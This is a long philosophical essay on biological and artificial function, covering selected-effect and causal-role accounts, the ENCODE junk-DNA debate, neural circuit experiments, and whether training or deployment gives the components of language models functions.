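A defender of the historical view can accept that Swampman's organs have no functions, but new mutations are a more serious problem because they really happen. Suppose a mutation gives one animal slightly better hearing. On every version of the view discussed here except possibly derived functions, the new feature has no function in that animal, however often it saves the animal's life, and acquires one only after selection has acted. A defender can consistently reply that the first animal was merely lucky, and that the view was partly meant to separate functions from lucky benefits. But a physiologist who wants to explain how this animal hears so well will need to know the feature's causal role, and its lack of a selection history won't matter to the explanation.

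### What is the frog snapping at?

Frogs catch flies by snapping at small dark things that move past them. Jerry Fodor asks us to suppose that, where frogs live, all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. Then every snap that caught a fly also caught a small dark moving thing, so selection seems to support both the description of the frog's detector as for detecting flies and the description of it as for detecting small dark moving things. If the frog snaps at a small dark pellet that someone flicks past it, the detector has made a mistake under the first description but worked correctly under the second.

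The difficulty remains without Fodor's unrealistic assumption, because a trait usually helps through a chain of effects. One of Neander's examples is an antelope population in which selection favours an altered form of haemoglobin. It takes up more oxygen, so the antelopes can graze on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer, and the better food makes them healthier and better at escaping predators. Each of these effects contributed to the selection of the altered haemoglobin, so each is a candidate for its function.

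The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. Neander argues that it can't have been selected for responding to food value or to membership of the fly family, because it was never sensitive to either. Millikan instead holds that the frog's internal signal means "frog food". Nicholas Agar combines the two answers as "small, dark, moving frog food", and Manolo Martínez prefers "fly". Daniel Dennett and, more recently, Karl Bergman accept that the case may have no single right answer.

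This disagreement shrinks once a theorist specifies which part they mean. The frog's visual system detects a moving speck, while getting food into the stomach also takes the tongue, the gut and a nutritious speck. But Millikan and Neander agree about how frogs evolved and still disagree about whether a frog makes an error when it snaps at a pellet, so knowing the full history would not settle the question.

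### Does selection do the work?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon raise a further objection that applies to every version of the theory, including Garson's. They argue that natural selection only preserves or eliminates traits, so an organism's parts must already be doing useful physical work before selection can preserve them. They conclude that a history of selection is a record of function and not function itself. They also point out that useful traits can lose out to slightly better ones. The simple light-sensitive patches that came before eyes were useful, and their replacement doesn't show that they lacked a function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon would define function by the work that an organism does now to keep itself from running down, which resembles the organisational account.

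A defender can agree that selection is a filter. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, and the theory identifies that pumping as the effect that explains why hearts exist today. It was never meant to explain how a heart pumps, which is a job for an analysis of causal roles. The displaced light-sensitive patches aren't much of a problem either, since selection had presumably favoured them over no patches before something better evolved. The objection about benefit is more persuasive, because it is odd for a theory of function to treat what a part does for a living organism as relevant only when it is in the past.

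### How much of the genome is functional?

Biologists faced the choice between accounts of function in 2012, when the ENCODE consortium published its survey of human DNA. The consortium had tested 147 cell types for signs of biochemical activity, such as a stretch of DNA being copied into RNA or a protein attaching to it. It counted a stretch as functional if it coded for a defined product or showed a reproducible biochemical signature. 80.4% of the genome met this criterion, counting any stretch involved in at least one such event in at least one cell type. News reports said the result had disproved the idea of "junk DNA".

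Evolutionary conservation gives a far lower figure. Selection removes harmful mutations, so DNA that matters changes more slowly than DNA that is free to drift. Researchers can compare the human genome with those of other mammals to estimate how much of it has changed less than expected. In 2014, Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that share at 8.2%, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%. Dan Graur and colleagues had complained in 2013 that ENCODE's figure implied that most of the supposedly functional genome could mutate without harm.

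| Criterion | What counts as evidence | Share of the human genome |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemical activity (ENCODE, 2012) | A reproducible signature in at least one cell type | About 80% |
| Evolutionary constraint (Rands and colleagues, 2014) | Fewer changes than neutral drift would produce | About 8% |

The gap covers more than two billion of the genome's roughly three billion letters. The choice of definition affects what a geneticist should expect from a mutation in a stretch that binds a protein but shows no sign of evolutionary constraint. The mutation may destroy a function if binding is enough for one, but there is no particular reason to expect harm if a function has to be a selected effect.

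Graur and colleagues blamed the high figure on the causal-role account, writing that under it the heart could have the function of adding 300 grams to a person's weight. That is unfair to Cummins, who requires a contribution to some capacity under analysis. ENCODE's 80% counts DNA that does something, whether or not anyone has identified a larger process to which it contributes, so it measures activity in the sense used earlier for the heart. Because proteins stick to many stretches of DNA by chance, Sean Eddy proposed putting random, artificial DNA into cells as a control, to see how much of it the same tests would label functional. W. Ford Doolittle asked what the survey would find in a lungfish, whose genome is many times larger than a human's. If it found many times more functional DNA, most biologists would doubt the test before concluding that lungfish are so much more complicated.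 Garson cites Doolittle's paper to show how biologists confuse two senses of "function" when they estimate such percentages.

The lower figure may be too low, because comparing species can miss functions that arose recently in humans, as well as DNA whose length matters but whose exact sequence doesn't. Members of ENCODE themselves argued in 2014 for combining biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence. Genetic evidence comes from changing a stretch of DNA and observing the effect.

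### The ring in the fly's brain

Neuroscientists often infer a neuron's function from what makes it fire. Elber-Dorozko (2026), in *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain?*, argues that this inference makes sense only if functions are historical. The argument starts from inference to the best explanation, in which evidence supports a hypothesis because the hypothesis would explain it. A neuron's response to the orientation of lines can therefore support a claim about its function only if the function explains the response. Elber-Dorozko argues that a causal role can't do this, because the response explains the causal role. Neurons can help an animal recognise objects because they respond to orientation, just as mercury works in thermometers because it expands when heated. But a history of selection could explain why the neurons respond as they do.

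The test case is how an animal keeps track of which way its head is facing. Theorists have a model of how a brain could do this, called a ring attractor. It has a continuous ring of stable states, one for each direction. The model stays in the same state without input, moves along the ring when the animal turns, and can jump to another state when the animal sees a landmark. It can't settle on two directions at once.

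In the fruit fly *Drosophila*, neurons that fit this model lie in a ring-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body. A single bump of activity travels around the ring as the fly turns, and neighbouring places on it represent neighbouring directions. Mice have no such structure. Their head-direction neurons are scattered among others, and no rule predicts a neuron's preferred direction. When researchers recorded many of these neurons in the mouse's anterodorsal thalamic nucleus and reduced the recordings to a few dimensions, the data formed an abstract ring, and position on it closely matched the direction of the head.

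Elber-Dorozko observes that the fly evidence is far more convincing, though both sets of neurons could play the same causal role, because the fly findings include more that needs explaining. The fly's neurons form an anatomical ring laid out in order of direction, and it is hard to imagine how this would arise unless evolution had shaped it for representing direction. The mouse neurons might instead belong to a larger population that does something else in navigation, and follow head direction only as a by-product. She therefore thinks neuroscientists should pay more attention to anatomy, development and gene expression, which carry traces of a part's history.

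One answer for a defender of causal roles is to reject the starting point and say that evidence supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true. Elber-Dorozko replies that current models say too little about how brains would implement them to work out these probabilities, and that failing to find the expected neurons rarely counts against a model. But a rough comparison may be enough. A ring ordered by direction is surely more likely in a brain region that tracks direction than in one that doesn't, and her own remark that the ring would be hard to explain otherwise seems to depend on a similar judgement.

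Another answer is that layout is evidence about causal roles. On Craver's account of mechanisms, a part's location and connections help show what it contributes. A ring attractor needs particular connections between neurons for nearby and opposite directions, and these are easier to trace when the neurons sit in order around a ring. That would make the fly example more convincing without appealing to the fly's ancestors.

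History may also give the argument less support than it needs. Elber-Dorozko allows that neural properties can exist because of structural constraints or neutral drift, as well as selection, so a historical explanation of a property need not assign it a function. Where selection did shape the ring, it did so because of the causal role that earlier rings played in the behaviour of earlier flies.

She is right that a part's present role can't explain how the part got its properties. But a researcher who wants to know only what the mouse's neurons contribute doesn't need that explanation. The researcher could shift their activity to the pattern for another direction and watch whether the mouse turns the wrong way. This would give evidence that can't be had from the neurons' scattered layout or their history.

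## Where could the functions of a trained network's parts come from?

A network's developers can save copies of it throughout training and can even repeat the training with something changed, so its history need not be lost, unlike the evolutionary history of a mouse's neurons, which mostly is. It is less clear whether training is the kind of history that gives parts functions.

A neural network is an artefact, and we usually explain what an artefact's parts are for by what its designer wanted them to do. A spark plug is for making sparks because an engineer put it in the engine to make them. Engineers designed the attention head as a general device for moving information between positions. But they didn't design what any particular head does with its weights, and nobody planned for GPT-2 small to have heads that copy names.

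### Does gradient descent select anything?

Training begins with random weights and a measure of error, the loss. For a language model, the loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes every weight w by this rule:

change in w = −η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the average loss over a batch of text. The gradient, ∂L/∂w, is the rate at which the loss rises as w increases and the other weights stay the same. The learning rate, η, is a small positive number. If the gradient is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.002. All the weights change together, and the procedure repeats with the next batch.

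Evolution by selection requires variants that perform better or worse than one another, and engineers sometimes imitate it. In 1997, Adrian Thompson described an electronic circuit for telling tones apart. A procedure had produced it by testing many variants, discarding the poor ones and breeding from the good ones. As with a trained network, nobody designed the circuit's parts. Some cells had no path to the working part of the circuit, yet fixing them at a constant value changed how well it performed. The selected-effect account fits such a circuit fairly well. Gradient descent, by contrast, keeps a single network and updates it at every step, so GPT-2 small's name movers were not selected in competition with versions of the network that lacked them.

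*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, draws another contrast between evolution and gradient descent. Evolution tests random mutations over whole lifetimes, so it strongly favours adaptations that help in many situations. Gradient descent averages the best small adjustments for each training example, so it can't find a change that is slightly worse for the current examples but valuable across a wide range of others. If that is right, comparing training with evolution may also mislead researchers about what kinds of parts to expect.

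Millikan's definition of function requires ancestors that did something more often than the alternatives did. Gradient descent can be described as selecting among all the small steps the network could take, but the steps not taken never existed as actual rivals. The gradient only measures what a slight change would do.

Parts of one network can still compete with each other. Suppose two routes lead from an input to an output, and each multiplies the signal by two weights in turn. For an input of 1, the output is y = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. If the target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − y)², gradient descent gives

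change in a₁ = η × (1 − y) × b₁

and similar rules for the other three weights. Let a₁ and b₁ start at 0.3, and a₂ and b₂ at 0.1, so that the routes have strengths of 0.09 and 0.01. Each step multiplies all four weights by the same factor, which keeps the first route nine times as strong as the second. With a small learning rate, the routes end up at 0.9 and 0.1. On its own, the second route would have grown to 1.

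The routes grow only while some error remains, and the first removes most of it. This resembles competition for a shared resource, which Garson's generalised account requires of a population. But training eliminates neither route, and the first ends up stronger only because it had a head start.

Many training procedures also shrink every weight a little at each step, a practice called weight decay. In its simplest form, the rule becomes

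change in w = −η × (∂L/∂w + λw)

where λ is another small positive number. A weight stops changing when ∂L/∂w = −λw. At that point, moving a nonzero weight slightly closer to zero would raise the loss. A weight that does nothing useful fades away, while one that helps persists because it helps. This comes close to what Garson calls differential retention, and it makes a better case for selection than the comparison with possible steps does. It has two weaknesses. Developers often stop training long before the weights settle, and lowering the loss is the same achievement for every weight. More is needed to show that training kept a head *for copying names*.

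### The case that training confers functions

Philosophers have mostly approached this question through an interest in meaning. On teleosemantic theories, an internal state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. If training can confer functions, it may therefore also determine what a language model's internal states represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that proponents usually think functions arise by natural selection "or by some other similar process", which could include training.

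Nicholas Shea's version, in the 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, requires an outcome that a system produces robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Something must also have stabilised the outcome, so that its past consequences help to explain why the system produces it now. Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, and so can learning with feedback. Shea's version doesn't require rivals, so it matters less whether gradient descent counts as selection. Suppose that a head copied names weakly early in training, that this improved the model's predictions, and that the updates strengthened the copying as a result. Feedback would then have stabilised the copying because of its consequences.

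A trained network's parts could also have what Millikan calls derived functions. People designed the training procedure to produce weights that lower the loss, so the weights might inherit a function from the procedure, much as the octopus's synapse might inherit one from an evolved learning mechanism. This account also needs no population, but it has the same problem as weight decay, since the function the weights inherit is to lower the loss.

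Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply a theory of this kind to language models. They emphasise fine-tuning with human feedback, a later stage of training that rewards the answers people prefer. People may prefer an answer because it is true, so this stage could favour internal states that track things in the world as well as patterns in text. Butlin (2021), in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, is more cautious about models that only predict text, because they perform only linguistic tasks. In Butlin's view, this prevents them from representing the concrete objects people talk about. Butlin thinks chatbots are better candidates because they may perform tasks that concern the world.

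Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language, whose evolution favoured functions such as feeding and fleeing. He argues that it loses its explanatory force when philosophers apply it to systems that training selects for producing adequate language. This objection is weaker against the claim that a model's parts have functions than against the claim that its states represent things in the world. If training favoured an attention head because it copied names correctly, copying names could be its function even if the model's use of those names doesn't refer to anyone.

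### Effects that training didn't favour

Accounts that base function on training need to separate functions from by-products, and a network's capacities can themselves be by-products. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat, and models it as a radiator. The model matches the bulb's heat, but the scientist has missed that the current runs through a thin wire in a glass tube to produce light, and that this mechanism gives off heat as a by-product.

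Elber-Dorozko criticises neuroscientists who train a network on a task and then treat it as a model of how the brain performs that task. People can play chess, but brains didn't evolve to play it, so a program trained only for chess is a poor guide to how people play. Other capacities are too narrow or too broad to have been optimised for separately. The same criticism applies to language models. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, optimised GPT-2 small to predict text in general. Finishing sentences about Mary, John and a drink may be too narrow a capacity for training to have optimised specifically, even if the model needs 26 attention heads to do it.

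The gradient gives each weight a single number that combines all of the weight's effects on the loss. If a head always raises the score of the right name and lowers the scores of all the pronouns, we can't tell from the gradient which effect training favoured. But a developer can train the network again on text where only one of the two effects reduces the loss, and see whether the head still forms. Biologists can rarely run a comparable experiment on an animal's evolutionary past.

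Some of a network's structure may be left over from its random starting weights. The two routes above ended up with different strengths only because they started with different strengths. Such leftovers matter because researchers can find apparent functions even in untrained networks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues report that several popular interpretability methods, including causal ones, can give plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions whose signal seemed to predict the emotional situations in the photographs. They had not corrected for the number of statistical tests they ran.

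On a training-based account, the parts of an untrained network have no functions. A method might still produce plausible explanations of them, so a plausible explanation of a trained component is weak evidence that training gave it a function. The same method should at least find much less in an untrained copy of the network. Méloux and colleagues ask more generally that researchers test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain they are.

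A component might also help only early in training. For example, a head could predict common word pairs until another part of the network learned to predict them better. The head would then be like a penguin's wing, which no longer does the flying it once evolved for. If any past contribution is enough, the head still has the function of predicting word pairs. If only recent training counts, it has that function only if recent updates preserved it because it predicted them. Weight decay makes the recent-training criterion easier to apply because useless weights should shrink, though a useless component can still survive if training stops too soon.

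Most assistants go through several stages of training, each with its own objective. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, regardless of whether the text is true or kind. Later stages may reward it for polite and accurate answers. A component can therefore form under one objective and get its present strength from another. Garson's example of the brain's reward system involves a similar conflict, but developers change a network's objective deliberately.

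### What is the unit of selection?

A claim that training selected a part has to specify the part. Researchers usually name a head or a circuit, but gradient descent adjusts individual weights. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) describes first thinking of circuits as "units of selection", which might even behave in ways that protect them from gradient descent, and planning to define a circuit precisely later. By the end, the missing definition seemed to be the main problem.

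The essay offers two pictures of where circuits come from, "prune" and "precipitate". The names suggest that training either thins out circuits already present in the random starting network or makes new ones form, as crystals form in a solution. The difference matters for function because pruning is close to ordinary selection. Competing circuits exist from the start, and some survive because of what they do. If circuits precipitate instead, there may be nothing to select until the circuit already exists.

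CarolusRenniusVitellius argues that a Darwinian picture of circuits makes very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and that the obvious choices don't seem consistent. In the case of the name movers, if the unit is a single weight, its only clear effect is to lower the loss. If the unit is one name mover head, its environment includes the other heads, such as those that turn its attention away from "John". If the unit is the whole circuit of 26 heads, its boundary comes from experiments on sentences that researchers made up after training, and training may not have shaped those heads as a group.

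The essay's proposal, which CarolusRenniusVitellius calls incomplete, is to work backwards by looking for parts that training selects together and calling those circuits. Saved copies of a network make this partly testable. A researcher could check whether the heads in a proposed circuit become useful at the same time, and whether preventing one from forming stops the others. Naomi Saphra, whose work features in Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Interpretability*, thinks most research on language models focuses too much on the finished product, and so studies their training. Even if the heads became useful together, a researcher would need another experiment to find out which of their effects led training to select them.

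### Functions from people's purposes

If training doesn't give a network's parts functions, the people who build and use the network might. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), the philosopher Hurshman argued that engineers' intentions don't give functions to the components of an opaque network, one whose workings the engineers don't understand. An engineer who intends a part to do something needs some beliefs about what the part does and how that helps, and the engineers who train an opaque network have no such beliefs about its components.

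The argument is convincing for an attention head that nobody has studied, because nobody can have meant the head to copy names without having thought about it. The argument doesn't apply to the purpose of the whole system, since a company knows what it wants its chatbot to do. By the same reasoning, a head could acquire an intended function later, if engineers found out what it does and kept it for that reason.

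Iwan Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, agrees that engineers lack these beliefs but denies that they need them. Williams, who presented this work in July 2026 at the conference of ESPP, the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, defines deployment functions in two steps:

1. A system has the deployment function G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
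2. A component has the deployment function F if it contributes to the system's function G by doing F.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only predicting the next token. A component that helps by retrieving the names of capital cities has the function of retrieving them, even if no one knows the component exists.

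Williams's main example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans wanted durable concrete but couldn't have conceived of these structures. Williams argues that the minerals nevertheless had the function of forming them, because the structures helped give the concrete the durability the Romans wanted.

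The second step looks like Cummins's definition, except that the investigator doesn't choose the capacity. For Williams, this makes malfunction possible. If a chatbot is supposed to give correct answers, a component that fails to make its characteristic contribution has malfunctioned, and hasn't just taken on another causal role. The same standard allows for misrepresentation. A component whose function is to carry information about capital cities misrepresents them when it fails to carry that information.

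The definition depends on the word "characteristic" to explain how a component can have a function it no longer performs. A component has a function if it contributes by doing F, but one that has stopped doing F no longer contributes in that way. Cummins's definition has the same difficulty with a heart that cannot pump. The problem is easy to miss in the Roman example because there are many pieces of concrete, so someone can compare a crumbling piece with sound ones. A head in a network is often one of a kind. In the most common cases, the head fails on only some inputs, and we can judge the failure against what it does on others. But if a corrupted file changes the head so that it never retrieves a capital city again, the standard must come from undamaged copies of the model or from the head's past. Williams wants functions to be independent of training history, which fits better with comparing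 copies.

Ablation and patching can provide direct evidence of deployment functions, as they can of causal roles, but these functions don't explain why a component is there. The minerals would have had the same function in the first Roman harbour wall, before anyone had seen how long it would last.

Williams also argues that deployment functions suit interpretability research better than training-based functions do. Researchers want to predict failures, correct them and build more useful models, and these aims concern what people now use a model for. That is a good reason to judge a component's success by its present use, but a weaker reason to set history aside, because a mismatch between what training favoured and what people now want can cause failures. An engineer who knows only that a component does nothing for politeness can't say when it will cause trouble, but could make a fair guess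 after learning what text it helped to predict during training.

### Whose purpose counts?

The first step of Williams's definition groups designers, deployers and users together, but they often want different things. Suppose a company deploys an assistant to help with programming and to refuse requests for help breaking into computers. One component detects dangerous requests and triggers the refusals. A criminal uses the assistant to look for ways into a bank's network, and the component misses a dangerous request.

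The component has malfunctioned for the company but not for the criminal, because it never contributed to what the criminal uses the assistant for and only obstructed it. Another component, which supplies details of software flaws, has a function both for the criminal and for a security engineer who uses those details to repair the bank's systems.

Williams could accept that functions are relative to people's purposes. The norms would still be real, since the company does want refusals and the criminal does want a way in. But a claim about "the function of this component" would be incomplete until someone said whose purpose they meant, just as a causal-role claim is incomplete until someone names the capacity. The choice would at least be among purposes people actually have, rather than among all the capacities that might interest an investigator.

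Another option is to rank the purposes and let the designer's or the deployer's override the user's. The definition contains no ranking, and any simple one would have problems. The designer's purpose can't always take priority, because companies build products on models that other companies trained, sometimes for uses the original developer never considered. Counting only regular uses, as Piccinini does in his account of contributions to goals, would exclude a criminal who tries something once but not a large group of criminals who keep trying. It seems better to accept that functions are relative to purposes, although this gives up part of the advantage over Cummins.

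It also means a component's function can change while its weights stay the same. If a second company uses the assistant to sort incoming messages by how dangerous they are, the component that set off refusals now has the function of sorting messages.

### Abuse in a polite assistant

Suppose a component formed in pretraining, when the model was learning to predict internet text. In online quarrels, it raised the scores the model gave to insults, which improved the model's predictions. Developers then trained the model to be a polite assistant. This barely changed the component but strengthened others that usually cancel its output. Later, a user pastes in an angry email and asks for help with a reply. The component becomes active, the others fail to cancel its output, and the assistant insults the user.

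| Account | The component's function | Is it malfunctioning when it produces the insult? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Raising the scores of insults, in an analysis of how the assistant comes to be abusive; none in an analysis of how it stays polite | No |
| Contribution to the assistant's own goals | None, if the assistant has goals and insults don't serve them | No |
| Contribution to people's goals | None, unless people regularly benefit from what it does | No |
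| Organisational | None | No |
| Selected effect, counting all training | Predicting abusive text | No, if an insult often follows such text on the internet |
| Selected effect, counting recent training only | Whatever later training kept it for, if anything | Only if it fails at that |
| Selected effect that is still useful | None, if predicting abuse no longer helps | No |
| Deployment, for the developer | None, unless it also helps the assistant to respond well | Only if it fails to give that help |
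| Deployment, for a novelist who wants abusive dialogue | Producing insults | No, if the novelist asked for one |

On the two selected-effect accounts in the table that base functions on training, the component has a function only if training is selection or something close enough to it. On the organisational account it has no function, because a model doesn't produce or maintain its own parts. The assistant may have goals of its own, depending on what counts as a goal, but an insult wouldn't normally serve a goal of being helpful.

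The row for all training gives the most informative answer. In internet text, angry emails often get insulting replies, so the component has done what it did when training favoured it. If it had produced the same insult in reply to a calm question about bread, it would have malfunctioned even by the standard of pretraining. An engineer could use this difference to predict which conversations are risky.

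The answer changes if the component also helps the assistant recognise abuse. It might mark the email as hostile so that the assistant can suggest a calmer reply. Later training could then have kept the component because it helps recognise abuse, and that would also be its deployment function for the developer. The insults would be a by-product, like the heat from a light bulb. Ablating the component would stop them, but it would also make the assistant worse at noticing when other people are being abusive.

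Almost none of the accounts therefore count the abusive component as broken, even though the assistant has failed to do what its developer deployed it to do. Williams's account can locate the failure in the components that usually contribute to politeness by suppressing abuse, because this time they didn't suppress the insult. An engineer who accepts that diagnosis would try to repair the suppression, while one who judges the abusive component by its causal role in the insult would remove it.

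## Why is it hard to assign functions to brain circuits?

Before repairing the abusive assistant, an engineer would want evidence about what each component does. Neuroscientists have gathered such evidence about brains for much longer than anyone has studied language models. They record the activity of a part of the brain, damage or silence it, or stimulate it. Each method has suggested functions that later studies gave reason to doubt.

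### Neurons that seem to track value

According to a popular theory of decision-making, an animal that chooses repeatedly between two actions keeps an estimate of the reward each one brings, called its action value. After every choice, the animal updates the value of the action it took:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

If the learning rate α is 0.1 and an action's old value is 0.5, a reward of 1 raises that value to 0.55. Researchers calculate the values of two actions from an animal's choices and rewards, then look for neurons whose firing correlates with one value but not the other. They have reported that between 12% and 40% of neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent action values.

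In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) applied the standard analysis for identifying action-value neurons to simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, unrelated to any choice. It classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, when chance should have produced slightly less than 10%. It classified the same percentage of simulated neurons that did track an action value.

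Action values change slowly because learning takes many trials, and the firing rates changed slowly too. Two slowly changing series often rise and fall together by chance. For example, a neuron that happens to fire faster in the second half of a session will match whichever action value is higher then. The analysis counts every trial as separate evidence of a match, although neighbouring trials mostly repeat each other. Collecting more trials doesn't help, and it makes false matches more common when firing rates drift randomly.

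Real neurons drift as well. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared recordings from unrelated experiments with action values from their own simulation, which those neurons couldn't have represented. The analysis still classified 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons. They suggest a stricter test, which checks whether a neuron's activity matches the action values from its own session better than those from other sessions. When they applied this test to an earlier set of rat recordings, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%.

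A neuron that passes the stricter test may still represent something else. An animal can learn which action to prefer without estimating the value of either, by becoming more likely to repeat rewarded choices. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner of this kind, whose neurons tracked its probability of choosing one of the actions. The standard analysis labelled 38% of them action-value neurons. The probability of choosing an action rises with that action's value and falls with the other's, so these neurons should correlate with both values. But neurons are noisy, and often only one correlation is statistically significant. The analysis then labels the neuron as if the other correlation didn't exist.

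In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) responded by reanalysing recordings from their earlier studies. Even with the stricter test, they found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in several parts of the rat brain, including the striatum. They add that the test may be too strict, because sessions with similar reward schedules produce similar action values. But most of the neurons they found also tracked the sum of the two values or the difference between them. No more than 23% of these neurons in any area of the rat brain responded to action value alone.

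The signals are therefore probably real, but it is unclear whether the brain computes action values or something that resembles them. Elber-Dorozko, in *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, points out that a significant correlation rules out only a complete lack of relation between a neuron's activity and a variable. With enough data, almost any indirect relation will produce a significant correlation.

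### From brain activity to mental process

Researchers who interpret brain scans may know that a region is active when people use language, see it active during a new task, and conclude that the task involves language. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference. It is deductively invalid because other processes can activate the same region, but the activity can still be evidence that the task involves language. That evidence is stronger when the region responds more selectively to language.

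Poldrack estimated the selectivity of Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe known for its connection with language. A database of imaging results contained 869 comparisons from studies of language, and 166 of them (19.1%) showed activity there. So did 199 of the 2,353 other comparisons (8.5%). Suppose a researcher starts out thinking that a new task is as likely to involve language as not. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it does, given activity in Broca's area, is

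(0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

The activity raises the probability from 50% to 69%, which by the usual convention is weak evidence. A researcher who started at 20% would reach only 36%. Low starting probabilities are common because researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes that the task wasn't designed to involve.

Poldrack got these figures by searching a cube of brain 20 millimetres wide, where activity raises the odds that language is involved by a factor of 2.3. For a 4-millimetre cube at the same place, the factor was 4.5, so looking at smaller regions helps. But the database sorted mental processes into very broad categories, such as "language" and "attention", and Poldrack thought powerful reverse inferences would need a much more detailed classification.

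### A song that survives the damage

Recordings can't show whether a part of a circuit affects behaviour, which is one reason to silence it. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues did this in zebra finches, whose males learn a courtship song (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, 2015). A brain area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and another area, Nif, sends it excitatory signals. When the researchers injected Nif with a drug that silences neurons, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of young birds. On its own, this result would suggest that Nif helps to generate the song.

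The researchers destroyed Nif in other finches. These birds began singing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. They hadn't sung in the meantime, so they couldn't have relearned the song through practice. Experiments with rats gave the same puzzling result. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and silencing part of the motor cortex ruined their timing. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards it performed as well as ever.

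Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain, to see what happens in the first hours. HVC's activity dropped sharply, and some of the first songs were badly distorted. The background activity came back within hours, and by the second day the song had returned to its old form. The researchers suggest that HVC needs a certain level of excitation and that its neurons adjust when they lose a source of it. A computer model with this kind of adjustment lost and recovered its song in a similar way.

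Otchy and colleagues describe Nif's role in adult song as permissive. Singing depends on Nif's activity but takes no essential information from it, much as a radio depends on its plug. An instructive part supplies information or computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. HVC has adjusted to Nif's excitation, so a good analysis of how an intact finch sings should still mention it. Nif therefore has a modest causal-role function, although the silencing experiment is misleading about what that function is.

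Permanent damage can mislead in the opposite direction. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted inhibitory neurons within HVC itself in finches. By the tenth day, the birds' songs no longer resembled the originals. The songs later recovered, although HVC's activity only partly returned to its earlier pattern. A researcher who first listened to these birds after the recovery might have concluded that the muted neurons had never mattered for song.

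A backup can also hide a part's contribution. Electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus makes an animal's eyes jump to a new position. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques, losing one of these areas impairs such movements only temporarily, but losing both impairs them persistently. Language models can also compensate for an ablated component, which researchers call self-repair.

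### Switching neurons on

Stimulating one part of the brain can disrupt other parts. When Otchy and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the motor cortex of rats trained to press a lever, the rats' lever-pressing got worse, even though rats keep this skill after that area is destroyed. Stimulation that produces a behaviour is therefore stronger evidence of an area's function than stimulation that disrupts one.

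*Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) discusses a famous experiment from Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory. Researchers identified neurons in a mouse's dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that were active while the mouse was in an unfamiliar place. They then activated those neurons with light while giving the mouse foot shocks somewhere else. When the mouse returned to the first place, it froze in fear, although it had never been shocked there. The researchers concluded that the neurons stored a memory of the first place and that the experiment had attached a false fear to it.

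Neuroscientists often summarise such findings by calling a circuit "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour. A circuit is necessary if silencing it makes the behaviour fail, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a recent review, uses both terms for experiments on memory in the dentate gyrus.

Philosophers use "necessary" and "sufficient" more strictly. A necessary condition is one without which something never happens, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study*, Grace Lindsay discusses a claim that a structure in the brainstem is necessary and sufficient for the cries of mice. A mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords to cry, so the structure alone is not sufficient. Lindsay writes that sufficiency "is always a conditional claim".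 The same problem arises inside the brain, where the effect of activating one area depends on the state of all the areas between it and the muscles. Experimenters can rarely measure those states, so a laboratory with a slightly different set-up may reach a different conclusion.

Necessity is conditional as well. Finches need Nif to sing properly on the day they lose it, but not two days later. The strict sense of "necessary" also excludes parts that plainly matter, such as each of the two eye-movement areas. Nature's *The phrase ‘necessary and sufficient’ blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018) gives the example of the Mauthner cell, which is responsible for a fast escape reflex in fish but doesn't meet the strict standard. Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara, whose criticism it reports, prefer "indispensable and inducing". "Inducing" avoids the problem with "sufficient", but "indispensable"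 would be just as wrong about Nif as "necessary" is.

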